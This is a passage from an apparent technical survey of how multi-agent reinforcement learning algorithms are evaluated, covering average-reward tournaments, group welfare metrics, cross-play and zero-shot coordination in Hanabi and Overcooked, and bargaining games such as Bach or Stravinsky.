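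In Chicken, an algorithm that targets stationary opponents must earn nearly 4 against a player who always yields, since the best reply is to dare. It must earn nearly 1 against anyone, because yielding guarantees that much. Compatibility, the standard for self-play, also requires only about 1, the payoff of the player who yields in the equilibrium where the other dares. Two copies could meet this requirement and still earn much less than the 2.5 each would get by taking turns. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also satisfies compatibility. Powers and Shoham had criticised the focus on one-round equilibria, but compatibility still depends on them.

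They then built an algorithm, MetaStrategy, to meet all three requirements for stationary opponents. It combines three simple strategies:

1. It starts as a bully, committing to the strategy that pays best if the opponent gives in and plays a best reply. In Chicken, it dares.
2. If bullying isn't paying off, it may switch at random to playing a best reply. Two copies in Chicken will both dare at first, until one of them switches and yields.
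3. After this trial period, it checks whether the opponent's mix of actions has stayed the same. If so, it settles on a best reply to that mix. If not, it keeps bullying if that has worked, and otherwise plays a best reply to the opponent's recent moves.
4. If its average payoff ever falls below the guaranteed level, it plays the maximin strategy for a while.

The algorithm's design reflects these requirements. It checks for a constant opponent to achieve targeted optimality, and it uses the maximin strategy for safety. Powers and Shoham also made its best reply slightly generous to the other player so that the algorithm would do well enough in self-play.

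In a tournament with ten other players, on games from a generator called GAMUT, MetaStrategy earned more than any other player against every opponent except itself. A player that always bullied earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy did, because MetaStrategy gave in. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, which sometimes found outcomes with high total payoffs that MetaStrategy does not consider. This omission fits the weakness in the compatibility requirement, which gave the designers no reason to look for anything better than an equilibrium.

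### Average reward as the measure

All of these criteria are partly substitutes for average reward. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) argue that the best algorithm is the one that earns the highest average reward, and that guarantees such as convergence and safety matter only as far as they help it do so. Two years earlier, Lipson and Leyton-Brown had written that there was no single way to evaluate a multi-agent learner.

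Their earlier paper shows why counting wins would be a poor alternative. A player wins a round by earning more than the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat wins the first round and ties the rest, for an average payoff of just over 1. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat wins no rounds but averages 3.

Zawadzki and colleagues ran eleven algorithms on 600 two-player games from 13 GAMUT generators. In each game, every algorithm played every other and itself, for a total of 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. They scaled payoffs to between 0 and 1 and scored only the last 10,000 rounds.

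Ordinary Q-learning, which does not model its opponent, had the highest average, 0.714. RVσ(t) averaged 0.710, too close to Q-learning to separate the two. Both did significantly better than the rest, including AWESOME, MetaStrategy and GIGA-WoLF, a descendant of WoLF. Choosing actions at random averaged 0.480. Q-learning was best or tied for best on 10 of the 13 types of game.

Algorithms built for a particular criterion often did worse on it than Q-learning. Minimax-Q is designed to secure the guaranteed payoff, but it fell short of that payoff in 28.9 per cent of its matches, compared with 1.8 per cent for Q-learning. This may be because Minimax-Q had trouble learning the payoffs accurately. MetaStrategy, despite its safety requirement, reached the guaranteed payoff in only 68 per cent of its matches against one older algorithm. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the average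 over a long enough match and allows a small shortfall, while the experiment scored only the final rounds.

AWESOME achieved its goal, nearly always converging to an equilibrium in self-play, but it earned less in self-play than against other algorithms. The researchers' version aimed for the first equilibrium their software found, which could be bad for both players. Conitzer and Sandholm's criteria did not specify which equilibrium to choose.

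Regret, which CFR uses for learning, can also serve as a metric. Zawadzki and colleagues measured it against the best single action for the whole match, assuming the opponent's moves would have stayed the same. That assumption can be badly wrong. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, each has a regret of 1 per round, because defecting against a cooperator scores 4 instead of 3. But a player who defected every time would soon score only 1 per round, because the opponent would defect in return.

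Even so, for all eleven algorithms, higher reward tended to go with lower regret and with play closer to an equilibrium. The clearest exception was the Traveler's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes for both players. In that game, moving towards the equilibrium or reducing regret usually went with lower reward. A researcher who selected algorithms by closeness to equilibrium would therefore have chosen reasonably well on most of these games and badly on a few. But 58.5 per cent of the games had only one equilibrium, so the players in them did not have to choose between equilibria. The metrics might agree less in a set of games where players face that choice more often.

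Zawadzki and colleagues also treated the choice of algorithm as a game, with the average rewards as payoffs. This is close to the equilibrium problem in Shoham, Powers and Grenager's list. When Zawadzki's group resampled their data to allow for chance, both players choosing Q-learning was an equilibrium about 90 per cent of the time.

Q-learning's success doesn't prove that the more elaborate algorithms were badly designed. Q-learning had only three settings, all easy to choose, while the researchers took most of the other algorithms' settings from published papers without tuning them. GIGA-WoLF's settings came from experiments that ran for ten times as many rounds and were designed to produce smooth graphs. The exception was RVσ(t), whose published settings did so badly in early trials that the researchers picked better ones by hand. It finished level with Q-learning.

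Average reward also depends on who else is in the tournament, as total bankroll did in the poker competition. The eleven players included one that chose at random and two versions of minimax-Q, and removing them could change the averages. Only the last tenth of each match counted, so the averages did not penalize an algorithm for learning slowly.

### Four measures for a group

One player's average reward doesn't measure how the others are doing, which matters if the goal is to manage a fishery or run a warehouse. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number can adequately describe a group whose interests partly conflict. They studied a game in which players collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If players pick every apple in an area, none grow there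 again until the game restarts. Players can also "tag" others with a beam to remove them from the game for 25 steps.

They describe each group with four metrics, each averaged over episodes. In an episode with N players and T steps, Rᵢ is player i's total reward.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ Rᵢ / T | Total reward per step |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ) | 1 when everyone earns the same |
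| Sustainability | (1/N) × Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step at which player i collects a reward | Higher when players still find apples late in the episode |
| Peace | (NT − total steps that players spend removed) / T | Average number of players in the game |

Suppose four players collect 10 apples each in one episode, and 37, 1, 1 and 1 in another. The total is 40 both times, so efficiency is the same. In the first episode, all the differences between players are zero, so equality is 1. In the second, the player with 37 differs by 36 from each of the other three. The formula counts every pair twice, which gives 2 × 3 × 36 = 216, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320. Equality is 1 − 216/320 = 0.325, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four players, which occurs when one player takes everything.

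Equality would also be 1 if each player collected only one apple, so it is hard to interpret without efficiency. Deciding how much of the harvest to give up for a fairer split requires a welfare function, which the four metrics don't provide.

Perolat and colleagues trained a group of independent learners and tracked these metrics. At first the players moved at random and found plenty of apples. They soon learned not to tag, so the peace metric rose. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map. At the worst point they gathered less than half as many per episode as they had when moving at random.

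From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, while peace steadily fell. The players had learned to tag each other, which kept more of them out of the game at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back. Judged by efficiency alone, the group would have looked much as it did at the start, but it had gone from wandering about peacefully to fighting constantly.

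Perolat and colleagues say they aimed to understand how groups behave, the first of the four problems above. They were not ranking algorithms. Their results show what a ranking by total reward could miss, but not that such a ranking led anyone to choose a worse algorithm.

### How a team gets its score

Two teams can also earn the same reward in different ways. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a cooperative task in which agents choose jobs at different places on a map. If several choose the same job, the nearest agent gets it and the others lose a step. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of algorithms across nine versions of the task. In 121 of them, the two average rewards were within 1 per cent of each other, but in 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many steps to such clashes as the other.

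The pairs overlap, so one unusually clumsy algorithm could account for several of the 38. The clashes may also matter little, because they barely affected the reward. They would matter to an operator whose robots use power while they wait, but power use could be part of the score.

Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for clashes to see whether changing the goal would help. The rate of clashes fell by 22.4, 11.7 and 3.8 per cent, while reward for the original task changed by less than 0.4 per cent. As with fairness in Cleanup, training on the original score alone had not produced an improvement that would barely have affected that score. The order of the three algorithms stayed the same, so this metric affected their behaviour more than their ranking.

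Process measures can mislead too. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, an algorithm called MAPPO made about one delivery every eight episodes, while its relative IPPO made 2.7 per episode. MAPPO also had far fewer blocked movements, which could be mistaken for better teamwork but probably happened because its robots hardly did any work.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) applies similar measures to language-model agents in mixed-motive games. It defines forgiveness as the probability of returning to cooperation after the other player has defected, and retaliation as the probability of defecting in response. These measures can distinguish players with identical rewards. Tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates both earn 3 per round against another tit-for-tat, but only tit-for-tat would retaliate if its opponent defected. No one defects in those matches, so measuring the difference requires an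 opponent that sometimes does.

Coercion is harder to detect because a threat may work without anyone carrying it out. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* (2026) describes a simple foraging game in which one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others but they can't penalise it. The group reached high rewards, and standard metrics barely distinguished it from a group of equals. A coercion index, which tracks how far the others give way to credible threats, revealed the difference. Perolat and colleagues' peace metric might well miss it, since it counts only players that someone has removed. The game was designed to contain a tyrant, though, and coercion is harder to find when researchers don't know in advance where it might occur.

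### Choosing metrics after the results

With more metrics, there is a greater risk that researchers will report only the ones that make their algorithm look good. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for team combat, records 16 metrics per game by default and can record 11,192. Suppose a new algorithm is exactly as good as an old one on all of them, and a researcher tests each metric for a difference at the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate. About 560 of the 11,192 would show a significant difference by chance, and about half of those would favour the new algorithm. Even with the default 16, the chance that at least one would falsely favour it is about one in three if the metrics are independent, and lower if they are related.

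So far, researchers in cooperative learning have more often used too few metrics than too many. Gorsane and colleagues found 12 general types of metric in the papers they reviewed, but those papers used only one type in 19 of the 29 test environments. On some benchmarks, custom already limits which metrics researchers choose. About 81 per cent of the StarCraft results used win rate, whereas results on a set of simpler movement tasks were split mainly between two ways of reporting reward.

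The best reply to the objection is that researchers can choose the metrics before they run any experiments. A standard testing protocol, which Gorsane and colleagues recommend for other reasons, could list the metrics for each benchmark and require authors to report all of them. Extra metrics would then make selective reporting harder, since an author who had to publish both efficiency and peace scores could not report a good harvest and leave out a rise in fighting.

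A fixed list only moves the choice from the author to the benchmark's designer, who may favour a particular method or overlook something. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on researchers' judgement about what to measure. A new game may also produce behaviour that no one thought to put on the list. Authors could report unplanned metrics if they labelled them as unplanned, and other researchers could test those findings on new training runs.

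Adopting a standard metric also makes it a target. If reviewers rewarded a low rate of blocked movements, designers could achieve it with robots that stand still. Cardei and colleagues suggest keeping the training goal separate from the diagnostic measures and using the diagnostics to explain results. That would protect the diagnostics from Goodhart's law only as long as no one used them to select algorithms.

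## Testing agents with partners they did not train with

In purely cooperative games, the players share one reward, so researchers have less reason to disagree about the metric. The choice of partner still matters, because two policies that trained together can develop private conventions, such as always swerving left to avoid a collision, that work well between them but fail with anyone else.

### The cross-play matrix

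To find out how much an algorithm relies on such conventions, a researcher can train it several times on a two-player game, with different random numbers each time. Each run produces a policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The researcher pairs player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and records each pair's average reward in a square table called the cross-play matrix.

Suppose both players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 if they don't. Runs 1 and 3 settle on the left lever, and run 2 settles on the right one:

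| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs on the diagonal trained together, and their mean is the self-play score, here 1. All the other pairs come from separate runs, and their mean is the cross-play score, here 2/6 or about 0.33. For S runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use definitions equivalent to

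Self-play score = (1/S) × Σᵢ J(i, i)

Cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σ J(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

J(i, j) is the expected reward when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. The gap between the two scores, 0.67 in this example, is the usual sign that an algorithm relies on private conventions.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly more complex lever game to show that the two scores can favour opposite choices. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so the players can't agree in advance on a particular one, such as the third from the left.

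An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0. A partner from another run has only a one-in-nine chance of having settled on the same lever. The lever that gives 0.9 is the only one that both players can single out without a label.

| Choice | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine levers that pay 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

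A designer who selects policies by self-play score will always reject the 0.9 lever, which is by far the better choice with a stranger.

Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination. They give the example of several companies whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic. The companies can agree on a learning algorithm but can't train their cars together, so they need an algorithm whose separately trained policies will work together the first time they meet. In zero-shot coordination, all the players share one reward. In games where they don't, cross-play can also fail because partners have different ideas of fairness.

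### Other-Play and Hanabi

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend a turn giving a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

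Before 2020, most Hanabi researchers measured self-play scores. The leading reinforcement learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averaged almost 24 points in self-play. When Hu and colleagues paired SAD policies from different training runs, the average fell to 2.52. In one pair, a player hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the partner took it to mean "play your second card".

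Their remedy, Other-Play, makes such codes useless during training. In every training game, it secretly shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A rule like "a blue hint means discard" then fails, while a rule that doesn't depend on particular colours still works. Formally, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

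E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. Always pulling the same one of them earns 1/9 on average, because the relabelled partner could be pulling any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so it still earns 0.9, and Other-Play chooses it.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 policies with each of four methods, using four network designs and three runs of each. Two of the methods also train the network to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard.

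| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a researcher who measured only self-play would have had no reason to keep Other-Play. The extra task raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, and earlier researchers had added it without trying to improve play with unfamiliar partners.

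Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. However, the self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies trained the same way with different random seeds. An agent can therefore do well with partners from other training runs and still be a poor partner for people.

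### Designing for the new score

Cross-play soon affected which ideas researchers kept. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents, and k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns to reply to a simpler version of itself. Both scored poorly in cross-play, and the paper reports them as failed attempts. Teams that included some of the same researchers still published new versions of both ideas in 2021, also designed for zero-shot coordination.

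Off-Belief Learning, another method from 2021, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. This prevents agents from developing private codes, but it can also prevent them from developing useful ones. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports that the method did badly in a guessing game where players have to communicate through hints that don't themselves affect the score.

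In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train partners that lose reward for coming near certain positions, so the partners must find other ways to do the task. The main agent learns to work with these partners as well as with copies of itself. In one test, four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. IPPO, an ordinary self-play method, scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues' method scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play, while no other method exceeded 236 in cross-play.

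Kang and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and deliver soup. The results show why the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a poor way to rank methods on its own. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, MEP, a population method, scored 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of only 4. Kang and colleagues' method scored 246 and 168, a gap of 78, but it scored twice as high as MEP with unfamiliar partners. It also did best in all five kitchens in tests with 40 human participants. The comparisons may have favoured their method, though, because they tuned it separately for each environment and ran the other methods from official code.

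In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the same designer on the same computers under two different evaluations, a comparison that the history of chess and deep learning could not provide. Their designers were coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a policy for a newer version of Overcooked. The researchers asked for the highest self-play score in some runs and for good results with independently written partners in others.

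More capable models wrote policies with higher self-play scores and larger gaps when the goal was self-play, and policies with higher cross-play scores when the goal was cross-play. This is good evidence that the goal affects the design, but the researchers also changed how they chose the final policy, using the highest self-play score in one condition and the model's own judgement in the other. The agents also never received a cross-play score while they worked, so the experiment tested the effect of a stated goal, not a measured result.

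### An arbitrary rule that wins

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a weakness in the problem that Other-Play is supposed to solve. They use a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, they see each other's choice.

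Without labels, the players can only guess in the first round, so they average 0 in that round. If they happen to match, they can earn 1 in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again. Each habit therefore earns an average of 0.5 per game, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if an agent from one run learns to repeat and an agent from another learns to switch, the pair will always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and average −0.5 per game.

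Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them all with the same randomly generated neural network, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They proved that an ideal version of this method is optimal for the formal problem, and in two small games the method achieved nearly the best possible cross-play.

Treutlein and colleagues considered this a flaw in the problem. The random network's outputs are as arbitrary as a private convention, and a stranger who didn't have the network would gain nothing from them. An algorithm could therefore score very well in cross-play by exploiting something its runs share. They proposed that designers should be able to share only high-level ideas, not code, settings or random numbers.

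### The same algorithm in different code

A strict test of that proposal would have several teams implement the same algorithm from its description. This is expensive, so nearly all researchers train one implementation several times, changing only the random seed. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut gives misleading results for Other-Play.

The researchers created 22 implementations by varying details that a paper might leave open, such as the type of neural network, how its weights start out, and whether the learning rate falls over time. They trained each implementation eight times on a cooperative card game called Yokai, producing 176 policies. They discarded the eleven implementations with self-play scores below 5 so that incompetent players wouldn't distort the comparison.

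Among the remaining 11, pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The shortcut therefore seems reasonable, although these intervals are compatible with a true difference of roughly 0.3 points.

To estimate these intervals, Wolski and colleagues used each policy in only one pairing within its implementation. Eight policies form 28 pairs, but each policy appears in seven of them, so one bad policy lowers seven scores. Treating all 28 scores as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

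The study covers one game, one zero-shot coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. All 22 implementations came from the same team, which chose the details to vary. Separate teams might interpret a paper in ways this team didn't think of. Half of the implementations failed the self-play test, so the finding applies only to teams that get the algorithm working properly.

### Partners from other algorithms

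*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes intra-algorithm cross-play, where partners come from other runs of the same algorithm, from inter-algorithm cross-play, where they come from different algorithms. The two tests can rank methods very differently. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, measured both in two-player Hanabi, using 40 agents from four self-play methods for the inter-algorithm test.

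| Method | Partners from the same algorithm | 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT, Hui and colleagues' method | 20.77 | 15.95 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |

Off-Belief Learning has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

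That conclusion depends on which unfamiliar partners matter. The 40 test agents all came from methods that encourage private codes. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best policy with such agents in the lever game is to pick one of the 1.0 levers at random, which scores 0.11 on average. Choosing the 0.9 lever would score nothing, because no self-play agent ever pulls it. A policy that makes sense with other sensible players can therefore look useless in this test.

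Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results support this objection. They tested policies with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions popular among human players. High-entropy IPPO, in the first row, is a form of self-play that keeps policies less predictable during training. Claude Fable 5.1 is a language model working as a coding agent.

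| Method | Partners from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-Belief Learning did badly with the 40 self-play agents but well with the bots trained on human games. High-entropy IPPO had the best cross-play score in the table but the worst scores with both kinds of bot. A researcher who used ordinary cross-play to choose between High-entropy IPPO and Claude Fable 5.1 would have picked the worse partner for both kinds of bot.

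The hybrid did well in every column. To make it, Chirra and colleagues gave a coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, a written description of the conventions and had it write a policy. They then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for imitating that policy. This method suits games like Hanabi, where people often agree on conventions before they play, but it also gave the hybrid information about the Will-Hanabi bot's conventions that the older methods lacked. The bots are also only stand-ins for human players.

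### Choosing a varied set of partners

Testing with people is slow and costly, and a collection of whatever agents happen to be available may contain many that behave alike. In 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ZSC-Eval*, proposed a more deliberate way to assemble test partners:

1. Train many candidate partners, each with the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for particular events. One cook might get extra reward for handling plates, for example.
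2. For each candidate, train a best reply, meaning an agent that works with that partner as well as possible.
3. Select the set of partners whose best replies differ most from one another, and add some less skilled partners from earlier in training.

Selecting test partners by the best reply to each one helps because two partners can behave differently but have the same best reply, and testing with both would then measure the same skill twice.

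Wang and colleagues also replaced average reward with best-response proximity:

Proximity = J(agent, partner) / J(best reply, partner)

Suppose an agent earns 30 with a clumsy partner, and the best reply to that partner would earn 40, so the agent's proximity is 0.75. With a skilled partner it earns 100, but the best reply would earn 200, so its proximity is 0.5. Average reward makes the second result look better, while proximity shows that the agent fell further short of what it could have earned. The best replies come from ordinary training and may not be the best possible. If they aren't, the measured proximity is too high. Approximate exploitability has a similar weakness.

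Wang and colleagues checked the method by ranking five algorithms in two Overcooked kitchens and comparing the rankings with those from games with people. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' selection | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bots trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

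In Counter Circuit, an algorithm called HSP ranked first with people but fourth with self-play agents, and another called COLE had the opposite ranks. A team that tested only with self-play agents would have built on COLE, even though HSP ranked higher with people.

The sample is small, with five algorithms and two kitchens, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. HSP may also have an advantage in this benchmark because it trains with partners that have hidden preferences, much like the test partners. The designer has to list the events that partners might care about, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no list is likely to cover everything that happens in real use.

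Two of the commonly used kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, were also so easy that the algorithms' scores were too similar to show which was better. Adding several recipes to three of the old kitchens, including Forced Coordination, produced larger differences in score.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

A low cross-play score can come from gaps in what agents saw during training, as well as from incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb without agreeing on a convention with Alice. Yet self-play policies from different runs failed when paired, because each Bob had learned about only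 the few bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked had the same problem. They trained ten policies, recorded the situations that arose when policies from different runs played together, and used those situations as starting points for further self-play. The policies never trained with each other, so they could not develop conventions together.

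| Kitchen | Standard self-play score | Standard cross-play score | Self-play score with added starting points | Cross-play score with added starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In the other two standard kitchens, ordinary self-play already had almost no gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71, so incompatible habits may still matter there.

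This finding makes earlier progress harder to interpret. Agents that train with many different partners also encounter many more situations, so a better Overcooked score doesn't show that they have learned to coordinate. The same doubt applies to Kang and colleagues' results, because they used the original kitchens and their blocked positions push partners onto unusual routes.

The replacement, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and, in its new test kitchens, shows the recipe to only one of them. In some kitchens the cooks must work out signals during the game, using feedback on whether a delivery was correct. Adding starting points no longer helped much. In one of these kitchens, agents trained this way scored 161 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, and the best of the four methods tested reached only 6 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues expected that fundamentally new methods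 would be needed.

Twenty months later, coding agents had the highest cross-play scores in all six new kitchens. In the kitchen where the best earlier score was 6, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172, close to its self-play score of 174. Chirra and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens but still beat every earlier method, and coding agents also did well in two kitchens that the researchers had just designed.

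Policies written by different companies' models worked well together too. This is a harder test than changing the random numbers, but the models may have learned similar background knowledge in training, which would make them less independent than networks trained from scratch. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped, and note that people also rely on it when they cooperate with strangers.

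## Test games with more than one fair outcome

Partners in Hanabi or Overcooked may misread each other's signals, but they want the same result. When interests partly conflict, two agents can understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate, because each holds out for a different deal.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working paper last updated in March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer sends an agent to purchase a house, authorized to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows this and is free to accept, the buyer gets a good price. But if the seller has already made a binding commitment to hold out for $19,000, there is no sale, even if both sides would have preferred one. Stastny and colleagues suggest that companies that train AI systems separately could get stuck in the same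 way, because training could commit each system to a different way of sharing the gains.

They argue that the usual mixed-motive test games hide this problem because each has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. In the Coin Game, another popular test, a red player and a blue player pick up coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The cooperative solution is therefore for each to collect only their own colour. An algorithm can do well in both games without choosing between rival ideas of fairness, so researchers who select algorithms with these games may keep methods that fail when a game has more than one fair outcome.

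Jesse Clifton, one of the paper's four authors, described its purpose in an overview of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Clifton wrote that the paper was "intended to help shape multi-agent ML research" through its evaluation criteria. One of these was cross-play, including between policies whose developers had different goals for the group.

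### Bach or Stravinsky

The working paper's main example is a version of a classic game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences is a bargaining problem. If the players meet repeatedly, they can also alternate between the concerts, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

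To decide which outcome is best for the pair, someone has to choose a welfare function. Three common ones each favour a different outcome:

| Outcome | Total payoff | Worst-off player's payoff | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Alternating (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Always Stravinsky (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 |

Economists call these the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree, which is 0 here. If the players choose Bach in a fraction p of the rounds, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest when p is one half.

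A developer could defend any of these choices. Bach creates the most value, Stravinsky treats the players equally, and alternating is a compromise. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have separately trained their agents with incompatible welfare functions.

Some bargaining problems don't allow this. If the two concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players could choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, and average 2.5 each. That solution is acceptable under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which. Taking turns at daring is a similar solution to Chicken. Some one-sided demands are also easy to reject. If one equilibrium has payoffs of (15, 10) and another has (1, 11), player 2 would gain a point from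 the second, but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. The difficult cases are asymmetric games in which reasonable welfare functions rank the outcomes differently.

### Two algorithms that learned to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms known for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that ordinary learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent tries to influence what the other player learns. At each update, it does three things:

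1. It predicts the small change that the other player, if it is an ordinary learner, will make to its policy.
2. It works out how that change would differ if its own policy were slightly different.
3. It adjusts its own policy to earn more after the predicted change.

An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given the two policies' settings, θ₁ and θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to increase

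V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∇V₂

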